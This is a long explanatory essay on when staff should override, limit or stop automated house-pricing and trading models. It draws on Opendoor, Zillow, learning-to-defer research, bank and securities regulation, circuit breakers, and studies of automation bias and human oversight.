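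### The August slowdown

The first real strain came a few weeks after that call. Nejatian said the last two weeks of August were among the worst for housing in years, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). In September, Opendoor lowered its third-quarter forecast for contribution margin from 4 to 4.5 per cent to 3.2 to 3.5 per cent, and for revenue growth from at least 20 per cent to 10 to 15 per cent. It also said that its first profitable twelve-month period, on one of its adjusted measures, would start six to eight weeks late.

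Opendoor could have held out for better prices, but Nejatian chose to "price to clear". He said the old company had protected its margins by letting houses sit, and that this had made the business worse. The decision fits his strategy, but he and his managers made it, so even at a company that trusts machines to price houses, people still decide how much margin to give up for a quick sale.

Even after a bad fortnight, the lower forecast was still above the 2.2 per cent Opendoor had earned a year earlier. But the new approach has not faced a large fall in prices. The company owned 5,459 houses at the end of June, worth $1.85 billion on its books. Each 1 per cent fall in their resale value would cost about $18 million, more than a third of the contribution profit for the whole second quarter. Kawa, in *LIVE BLOG*, noted that buying in high volume had arguably caused the company's earlier troubles,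 although holding houses for less time could offset the risk.

The results also cannot isolate the effect of following the model, because Opendoor changed its spreads, its inspections and the way it reached sellers at about the same time as it cut staff. By early 2026 about 35 per cent of its weekly volume came from Cash Plus, a product that ties up less of Opendoor's own money in each house. Asianet Newsable's *OPEN Stock Has Lost 46% Since New CEO Took Over* (2026) reports that the company also moved into mortgages and closed its operations in India. To learn whether the model prices houses better without people, Opendoor would have to let analysts price a random sample of houses and compare the results.

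### Stable conditions

The main objection to following the model is that the evidence for doing so comes mostly from stable conditions. Researchers generally tested a formula on people much like those in the data used to build it, so the link between features and outcomes, P(y|x), had little chance to change. When that link does change, which is called concept drift, a consistent model repeats the same mistake on every house. An analyst who knows that mortgage rates jumped last week may then be useful, despite being less consistent than the model.

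Defenders of the model can partly answer this objection by proposing faster rebuilds. A model can learn from other people's sales, which close every day, so developers need not wait for the firm to resell its own houses. In the earlier example of a 4 per cent fall in prices, the invented firm lost about $75 million on the houses it bought in 90 days. If it had rebuilt its model within 30 days, it would have lost about $25 million. That is still a large loss, given that a manager who knew the right number could have made the correction in an afternoon.

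But the manager may not know it. Experienced staff learned the market from the same past sales as the model, and they wait just as long to find out whether a new price was right. They may notice a change but badly misjudge its size. If prices have fallen 4 per cent and managers cut their offers by 10 per cent, the low offers make adverse selection worse. Nejatian blames something like this for Opendoor's weak results in 2025, though he has an interest in blaming his predecessors. In August 2007, some quantitative funds similarly cut their positions during sudden losses and missed the rebound days later. The useful comparison is between the model's errors and the staff's in the weeks after a shift, and the studies that Meehl and Grove collected offer little evidence on that.

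## The case for letting qualified staff change individual prices

The case for overrides is strongest in the weeks after a market shifts, when the model's data are out of date. Supporters accept that a formula usually does better than an expert with the same facts, but they argue that staff often have facts the formula lacks. An analyst who walks through a house can smell damp in the cellar and ask a neighbour why the last two buyers pulled out. Buchak and colleagues' iBuyer study suggests that ordinary buyers take such things into account.

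Staff also hear news about the market before it reaches the data. For example, a local estate agent might mention that three sales fell through this week. Such news is much more useful after a sudden change than in a steady market, where the model's recent sales already reflect most of what the agent could tell the firm.

Supporters of following the model would have the analyst record the new fact and wait for developers to add it, but developers need examples to measure its effect. If sale prices typically land within 5 per cent of the model's estimate and a feature lowers them by 3 per cent, developers need about a dozen sales with that feature to clearly distinguish its effect from chance. A town may never have a dozen houses beside a proposed crematorium. Even with enough examples, the invented firm makes 1,000 offers a day while it waits for the new version. Meehl made an exception for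 facts as decisive as a broken leg, and supporters of overrides would extend it to many less dramatic facts.

### When an override is worth making

Let k stand for everything an analyst knows about a house, including the model's estimate. Let c be the cost of the review, counting wages and any customers the firm loses through delay. An override is worthwhile when

E[loss from the model's price | k] > E[loss from the analyst's price | k] + c

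where E[… | k] means the average to expect given k. The losses must include the profit the firm misses when an owner turns down a low offer, or every cut would look wise.

Apart from the cost of review, an analyst who used k perfectly would never do worse than the model, because they could always keep its price. People disagree about how far real analysts fall short of that.

The condition also shows how sure an analyst needs to be. In the earlier example of hidden defects, cutting the offer on a defective house saved $4,600 on average, and cutting it on a sound house cost $700. If q is the chance that the defect is real, the cut pays when

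4,600q > 700(1 – q)

or when q is above about 13 per cent. So the analyst can be right to cut the offer on a house that is probably sound. The analyst in that example lost money because only 9 of the 108 cuts, about 8 per cent, were on houses with a defect.

### How much weight to give the analyst

An analyst who overrides a price doesn't have to throw the model's estimate away. If the model and the analyst each estimate a house's resale price, the firm can average the two and give more weight to the more accurate one. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning right on average, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tells us nothing about the other. Write M for the standard deviation of the model's error and A for the analyst's. The best weights are in inverse proportion to the variances, M² and A², which gives:

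Model's weight = A² / (M² + A²)

Combined error = √(M²A² / (M² + A²))

If the model's error is 5 per cent and the analyst's is 8 per cent, the model gets 64/89, or 72 per cent, of the weight. The combined error is 4.2 per cent, so the analyst improves the price despite being less accurate than the model.

Now suppose employers call their staff back to the office. Houses near stations rise in price and remote ones fall, so the model's error grows to 12 per cent, although it is still right on average. Its weight should drop to 31 per cent, which gives a combined error of 6.7 per cent. The analyst is no more accurate than before, but including the analyst's estimate now cuts the error by almost half instead of by about 15 per cent.

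If the model estimates $382,000 and the analyst $362,000, the best combined estimate is about $376,000 before the shift and $368,000 after it. A firm that kept the old weights would have an error of 8.9 per cent, which is higher than the error from using the analyst's estimate alone.

The example assumes that the shift does not make the analyst less accurate. If the shift doubled the analyst's error to 16 per cent, the model should get 64 per cent of the weight, even though the shift also made the model less accurate.

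A different problem arises when the analyst's errors are correlated with the model's. This can happen if both rely on the same recent sales, or if the analyst looks at the model's figure first and adjusts from there. The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two always err together.

| Situation | Model error | Analyst error | Best weight for model | Combined error |
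|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift, independent errors | 5% | 8% | 72% | 4.2% |
| After the shift, independent errors | 12% | 8% | 31% | 6.7% |
| Before the shift, correlation 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 90% | 4.9% |
| After the shift, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 8% | 14% | 7.9% |

When the two estimates' errors are correlated, the analyst's estimate adds almost no accuracy before the shift. If the firm wrongly assumed the errors were independent and used the 72 per cent weight, the combined error would be 5.1 per cent, slightly worse than the model's error alone. A firm that wants an independent opinion should therefore ask for the analyst's estimate before showing them the model's.

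The formula also fails if the shift adds bias. Suppose all prices have fallen 4 per cent and only the analyst has noticed. With 72 per cent of the weight on the model, the combined estimate is still 2.9 per cent too high. That is about $11,000 a house, which exceeds the invented firm's $7,000 margin. Unlike random error, this bias does not average out over thousands of purchases.

Overrides work best for information about a particular house. An overlay is a better remedy for an error that affects every house, because with overrides analysts would have to find and correct the error one house at a time. Still, a run of cuts may be how a firm discovers that it needs an overlay.

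### Choosing which houses to review

The firm has paid for most of a review by the time the analyst forms a view, so the cost matters mainly when it decides which houses to review.

Suppose each 20-minute review costs $30, and a more careful analyst still catches 9 of the 10 defects among the day's 1,000 offers but wrongly cuts the offers on only 1 per cent of the sound houses. Reviewing every offer would gain the firm about $34,500 a day and cost $30,000. If the firm could pick out 100 offers that contained 8 of the 10 defects, reviewing only those would gain about $32,500 and cost $3,000.

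Computer scientists have studied this kind of selection since the 1950s, mostly for classifiers, models that choose among fixed answers. For a firm that buys houses, the question might be whether a house will resell for at least its target price. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer back to work by Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, the classifier should decline whenever its best answer has a probability below 1 – d, where d is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer costs $10,000 and handing the case over costs $500, d is 0.05, so the firm should hand over any house on which the model is less than 95 per cent sure.

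Chow's rule does not account for who receives the case. If the model assigns 70 per cent confidence to its decision about a house, and analysts are right about such houses only 65 per cent of the time, handing the decision to an analyst makes it worse.

Learning to defer, a method that Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the expert's abilities into account. As Mou and colleagues set it out, the best rule is to defer when

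P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is the features the model receives. The expert may know things that x leaves out, so an expert can beat even the best possible model built on x. The rule cannot use that knowledge directly, because the system has to choose before the expert looks at the case. It can only use how often the expert has been right on similar cases.

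Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical way to train a system to either answer or defer to an expert, using samples of the expert's decisions. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers, and the system picks whichever option scores highest. Training rewards high scores for the correct answer, and also for "defer" on cases the expert got right. They proved that, in principle, minimising their training measure leads to the best rule.

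Researchers can also account for the burden of consulting an expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as α times the expert's error plus a fixed amount β, which is close to the override condition above. If α is 1 and β is 0.05, a case that the model gets right 80 per cent of the time and the expert 84 per cent should stay with the model, because the 4-point gain is smaller than the fixed 5-point penalty.

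For a firm that buys houses, the hard part is getting the data to learn when analysts price houses more accurately than the model. The firm needs the analysts' prices for many past houses, along with what each house eventually sold for. Some of these must be ordinary houses, because a firm that sends analysts only difficult ones can't learn how well they price the rest.

### When the selection rule goes out of date

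A router, the rule that decides which cases go to staff, can fail for the same reason as the model. Suppose that in last year's sales of three-bedroom suburban houses, the model's error was 5 per cent and the analyst's was 8, so the router leaves those houses to the model. After the return to the office, the model's error rises to 12 per cent. The analyst should now price those houses, but the router still relies on the old figures. The model's confidence estimate doesn't help if it is also based on last year's sales.

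*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on machines that learn by imitating experts, explains that no method can guarantee good results under every possible shift in the data unless it makes assumptions about the shift or can decline to act in some cases. Some methods abstain on individual cases, much as a firm might send unusual houses to analysts. Others can reject all the new data at once, which is closer to pausing the model.

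Abstaining works best when new cases look unfamiliar, as the 1920s bungalows would. After a general fall in prices, the houses look the same as before, so nothing prompts the router to send them to an analyst.

Some recent work deals with changes in the experts instead. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A similar decline in a pricing analyst would mean more false alarms, the mistake that made overrides lose money in the earlier example. Their system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and defers less when that record worsens. In tests with simulated experts, it beat ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026)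 allows for changes over time in which experts are available, as well as in how reliable they are.

These methods would help with tired analysts, but Mou and colleagues assume that the link between features and the right answer stays fixed, and a market shift changes that link for a pricing firm. Because outcomes arrive late, an analyst's recent record would also mostly reflect the old market.

A simple safeguard is to send analysts a small random sample of houses, whether or not the router selects them. If the model and the analyst make independent errors of 5 and 8 per cent, their prices would typically differ by about 9 per cent on a single house, but the average difference over 100 houses should usually be within 2 per cent of zero. An average difference of 4 per cent would be a strong sign that either the model or the analysts had gone wrong, though the firm would still have to work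 out which.

### How bank supervisors treat overrides

American bank supervisors have treated overrides both as a normal use of judgement and as a symptom of a weak model. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and widely known as SR 11-7, accepted that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output. It treated overrides as evidence that the model had limitations or was not working as intended, and told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how well they performed. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved on the model, the guidance said that the model often needed revision or redevelopment.

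The agencies did not say what counts as a high rate, and the rate alone does not show why staff override the model. Staff who override 20 per cent of prices may have found a fault in the model, or they may just distrust it. A bank can find out which by comparing the model's prices and the staff's prices with the eventual outcomes. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended a similar test, "parallel outcomes analysis", for changes to the model itself.

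Under this approach, developers should use successful overrides to improve the model, so that staff eventually no longer need to make them. For example, if analysts repeatedly cut offers near a new rail depot and turn out to be right, developers should add distance from the depot to the model.

The agencies also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A manager with a target for house purchases would probably complain about low offers but not high ones. The agencies added that a conservative adjustment may not stay conservative.

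In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, whose section on monitoring does not mention overrides. When a model no longer performs as expected, the agencies suggest "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", all of which affect many cases at once. Banks can still allow overrides, but SR 11-7 has more useful advice on how to monitor them.

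The agencies also narrowed their definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic like that in spreadsheets. In 2011 they had warned that user-built spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. A former Zillow employee alleged that staff there used a spreadsheet to add a fixed percentage to prices. If bank staff did the same, the percentage would probably not count as a model under the new definition, but it would still be an overlay.

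SR 26-2 is not enforceable. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, and the agencies deliberately moved away from that. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. It therefore applies to a bank's conventional pricing model but not to an AI agent that negotiates a loan with a customer. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA still called the request "planned" in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A mid-November review by the law firm Steptoe,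 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), does not list the request among the developments since April, which suggests that the agencies had not yet issued it. The FDIC has published its own request that touches on AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on examining banks' information technology.

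On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, including its use in credit decisions. It creates no new requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the framework's distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may also specify which actions a system can take alone and which call for "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". These written rules serve as a router, and they too can go out of date.

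Steptoe's lawyers add that naming a reviewer may not be enough, because the reviewer also needs the information, authority and practical ability to step in. An analyst who had to approve 200 offers in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each.

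## The case for fixed limits and a power to stop

An analyst who reviews one offer at a time can approve 200 purchases that each look sensible without noticing that the firm is buying twice as many houses as usual in one town. Supporters of fixed limits would let the model price each house and have staff control how much the firm buys at those prices. In calm conditions, managers and risk staff agree on limits, such as the number of houses the firm may buy in a town each week. If purchases exceed a limit, software restricts or halts the model without waiting for a meeting. Named staff can also stop it at any time, for reasons that no limit covers.

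Software can check every offer against a fixed limit before it goes out, whereas a manager may not hear about a surge until the monthly figures arrive. Limits are also easier to defend when they are set early. Anyone who proposes a pause in the middle of a record quarter has to argue against colleagues' targets and bonuses, but if the limit is set in January, nobody yet knows whose bonus it will reduce. Limits are easier to audit, too, because an auditor can check whether purchases passed 55 and whether the firm stopped, but would struggle to check whether a manager's confidence was justified.

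A limit can also work before anyone knows what has gone wrong. A cap on purchases would have reduced Zillow's losses whether its model or the alleged overlays caused them. If Zillow had capped purchases at 5,000 a quarter, about 30 per cent more than it bought in the second quarter of 2021, it would have bought 4,680 fewer houses in the third quarter. At the same average loss per house, its write-down for that quarter would have been about half as large. The figure of 5,000 benefits from hindsight. A cap also only helps if the people who want to exceed it cannot change it, and managers chasing market share might have raised this one.

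### Limits in securities trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made this approach law in November 2010, when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers and dealers with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look like mistakes, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The firm's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

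Brokers do not always keep to their own limits. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failings that include thresholds out of proportion to a firm's business, thresholds changed during the day without approval or a written reason, and temporary increases that the firm never reversed. Zillow's overlay also allegedly stayed in place after it was no longer needed.

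The European Union's rules are more detailed. Firms that trade by algorithm must follow technical standards known as RTS 6, which supplement MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Before an order leaves the firm, the standards require checks on its price, value and volume, on the number of messages the firm sends, and on how often a strategy repeats itself.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance on these checks, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns a trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader can dismiss the warning. A trader cannot lift a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit, and traders must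 not avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. The briefing interprets binding standards but is not itself binding.

Firms must also have their trading monitored in real time by both the trader and an independent risk team with enough power to challenge the trader. ESMA would not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and it does not think an IT department has the necessary powers. If something goes wrong, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls "kill functionality". To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from.

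Some firms now use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, and conventional software acts on them, often without human intervention. ESMA also expects firms to consider these signals when they set their limits. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change in a model's output. The same could happen to a house-pricing model that developers retrain every week.

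A firm can have limits that its staff do not fully understand. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that all had adequate pre-trade checks. But some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how they worked.

### The five-second pause

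In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes a temporary but severe shortage of buyers. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. From 2:30 to 2:45 p.m., orders to sell the E-mini far outnumbered orders to buy it. One trader, who was hedging other positions, accounted for about 9 per cent of the volume while active and kept selling even as the price recovered. Some other active traders partly withdrew.

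The E-mini then fell 12.75 points, or roughly 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) for CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. At 2:45:28 on 6 May, CME's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price rose when trading resumed. The software pauses trading if the latest price would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level) that would push the E-mini outside a range of 6 points in either direction.

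No human supervisor could have reacted in half a second, so this is good evidence for automatic limits in fast markets. It is weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have returned anyway after such a steep fall. Still, the pause suited the problem, because the market lacked buyers and the pause gave them time to arrive.

Pauses elsewhere worked less well. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges kept trading, and orders moved to them. CME Group points out that Accenture's shares fell to one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures pause began. The regulators' staff reported that market participants disagreed about whether the New York exchange had made the falls worse by driving orders away or softened them by attracting buyers.

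The market-wide limit was not triggered, because it required a 10 per cent fall and the Dow Jones index had dropped about 9 per cent. Even a larger fall might not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at the 10 per cent level after 2:30 p.m. Regulators later approved a first trigger of 7 per cent, which applies until 3:25 p.m. (Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

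### China's four-day circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is an automatic halt to trading after a large price move. China introduced one for its whole stock market in January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would end it for the day. The index fell through both levels on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. It did so again on 7 January, reaching the second level within two minutes of trading resuming. The market closed for the day 29 minutes after it opened, as Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

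The regulator said the breaker had a "magnet effect", drawing investors to sell as the index approached a limit, though it was not the main reason for the fall. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how a magnet effect can arise without panic. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their positions once the market closes, so they sell beforehand, and their selling pushes the price towards the limit. Data from before a limit existed will therefore understate how often the market will reach it, and regulators relying on them may set the limit too tight. A later version by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) adds an empirical analysis that supports the model.

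Investors in China also had ordinary reasons to sell. The yuan had just hit a five-year low, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), analysts said the breaker's trigger levels were too low and too close together. American exchanges had learned the same lesson in October 1997, when the market fell 4.5 per cent, trading stopped for half an hour, and the market reached the second trigger 24 minutes after reopening.

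The wider American limits were better tested in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on four days, triggering a 15-minute trading halt each time. It fell further after every halt but never reached the next trigger, at 13 per cent. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no evidence of a magnet effect at either level. The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with trading firms as advisers, so its members were partly judging their own rules. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a magnet effect to appear at 7 per cent. But the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, found in trading data that traders had tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The contrast with China suggests that a limit is less likely to attract trading if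 it is far from normal price movements and the next limit is some distance away.

### From shares to houses, loans and insurance

A trading firm can see a bad price in seconds, but a company that buys houses may not see one for months. A limit on losses would therefore take effect too late, much as Zillow's 200-basis-point range gave a late warning. The company needs limits on things it can count the same day, such as accepted offers. A lender could limit how many loans it makes each week to borrowers in one risk band, and an insurer could limit new policies by type of customer. If an insurer's model underprices young drivers, they will start buying more policies long before their claims arrive.

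An exchange can halt trading for everyone, whereas a house-buying firm can pause only its own buying. Other people's sales continue, so the firm can keep learning from them while it waits. But the pause alone will not correct the firm's prices. Buyers returned to the futures market after a five-second pause, while a pricing team might need weeks to find a fault and rebuild its model.

Kill functionality is also less effective for house purchases. A firm can withdraw offers that owners have not accepted, but it generally has to honour signed contracts, as Zillow did. Its limits should therefore count houses under contract as well as those it owns.

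The magnet effect should be weaker, because owners cannot see the firm's internal limits. They might rush to accept offers if the firm announced a pause in advance, so a pause should take effect at once. Staff can see the limits, however, and a regional manager with room for only ten more purchases this week might hurry them through, or record a house under a neighbouring town to get around a limit.

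### Limits for the invented firm

Suppose the invented firm's 1,000 daily offers are spread evenly over 20 towns. In each town it makes 50 offers a day, buys five houses and, with resale after 90 days, owns about 450. It might set these limits for each town:

| Measure | Normal | Warning | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted in a week | 35 | 47 | 55 |
| Houses owned or under contract | 450 | 540 | 600 |
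| Gap between the model's estimate and the offer | $32,000 | $28,000 | Below $25,000 |

If each owner independently has a one-in-ten chance of accepting, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √(350 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 5.6. Across the 20 towns, chance alone would produce about 25 warnings a year and about one stop every two years. Real demand varies with the season and advertising, so the firm would need to adjust the figures or put up with more false alarms.

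Suppose prices in one town fall 4 per cent, which makes the model's estimates about $15,000 too high. In the earlier example of adverse selection, 17 per cent of owners accepted an offer that was $20,000 too generous. At $15,000 the share might be about 15 per cent, or 53 acceptances a week. That triggers a warning but not an automatic stop, so someone has to decide whether to stop. If owners have not noticed the fall, acceptances may barely change and this limit will not detect the fall.

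The limit on houses held covers a different problem, slow resales. If buyers become scarce and resales halve, the firm's holdings in the town grow by two or three houses a day, even though it is buying no faster than usual. The firm would get a warning after 36 days and stop buying after 60.

The limit on the gap, or spread, restrains managers more than it restrains the model. The stop is at $25,000 because a smaller gap would not cover the firm's expected costs. An overlay that raised offers by 4 per cent would add $14,000, cut the gap to $18,000 and trigger the stop. Managers could avoid this by adding the overlay to the estimate instead, so the firm should measure the gap from the model's original figure. Even then, as with Opendoor's spread, the firm could not use the gap to detect an error in the estimate.

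The limit will sometimes block an overlay that is right, as a modest one probably was at Zillow in the spring of 2021. Risk staff could then approve a lower minimum gap for, say, 30 days, after which the software restores the old one. Any of the named staff should be able to stop purchases in a town without approval, but restarting them or loosening a limit should need the agreement of someone without a purchase target.

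## The case against relying on human oversight

When a limit triggers only a warning, someone still has to decide whether to stop the model. Critics of human oversight doubt that this person will decide correctly often enough to be relied on. They argue that reviewers miss many of a model's mistakes, especially after it has worked well for a long time. A firm can still benefit from a reviewer, because it can tell regulators and customers that a person checked the price, and it has someone to blame if the price was wrong.

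The case against relying on human oversight differs from the case for following the model, because a critic of oversight may think the model is badly flawed and still doubt that a reviewer will make up for its flaws.

### Losing the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants, where a computer runs the process in normal conditions. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. That usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

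Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose skill. When changing the output to a new level, they overshoot and have to correct, while a practised operator makes the change smoothly. This loss matters most in emergencies, when operators need more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use and learn from seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

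The same could happen at a pricing firm. Analysts who valued houses by hand for ten years can probably still do it a year after the firm automates, but someone who joins later may have only approved the model's prices.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. In a house-buying firm, a spread that widens automatically might keep margins steady while the valuations get worse.

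Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's job, which she called "an impossible task". A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are good.

Bainbridge's argument applies quite directly to the Opendoor employees who audit the machine alone. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice. A firm that automates to save on wages may be reluctant to pay for that training. But house prices move far more slowly than a chemical process, so an analyst who suspects a fault can spend a day looking into it.

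### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

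If pricing analysts reacted like the most experienced radiologists, analysts who would find about eight of the invented firm's ten daily defects on their own would find four or five after seeing the model's estimate. The defects they caught would save about $21,000 a day instead of $38,000. The real effect may well be smaller, because the researchers simulated the AI product and made an unusually large share of its suggestions wrong.

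Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it appeared to make them larger.

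How often reviewers accept wrong advice also depends on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0 per cent of responses from the general public followed wrong AI advice, compared with 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the American military academy. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. These rates are not directly comparable, because some count only cases where the advice was wrong and others count every case.

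The experiment closest to pricing comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants did timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict applicants' performance. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

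Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from a fair or a generic model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as readily as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the generic model favoured men, and those with the fair model favoured neither.

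Yet even when one applicant was clearly better according to the model, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the generic models' bias still influenced the professionals' choices.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and when its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. A human reviewer may therefore not take the customer's side.

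### Whom the reviewer protects

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest an automated system can protect it by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators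 made it worse, but she thinks the focus on them hid the role of the people who designed and ran the plant.

The Zillow analyst who had to explain why houses had not sold said he could not change the add-on to their prices. If so, he was in a similar position. Senior staff can also be blamed, as when Zillow's shareholders sued its executives.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and proposals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that staff can use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because reviewers are poor at telling good advice from bad. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges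 have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

Green's second objection is that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns. If officials trust an algorithm only when staff override it often, Green says, they should improve it or stop using it. He writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A lender can also advertise a model's accuracy to investors and tell a rejected applicant that a person made the decision.

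### Laws that depend on oversight

European law gives lenders a further reason to involve a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. European data protection authorities have said that a lender cannot avoid the restriction through token human involvement, such as having an employee click "approve" on every refusal.

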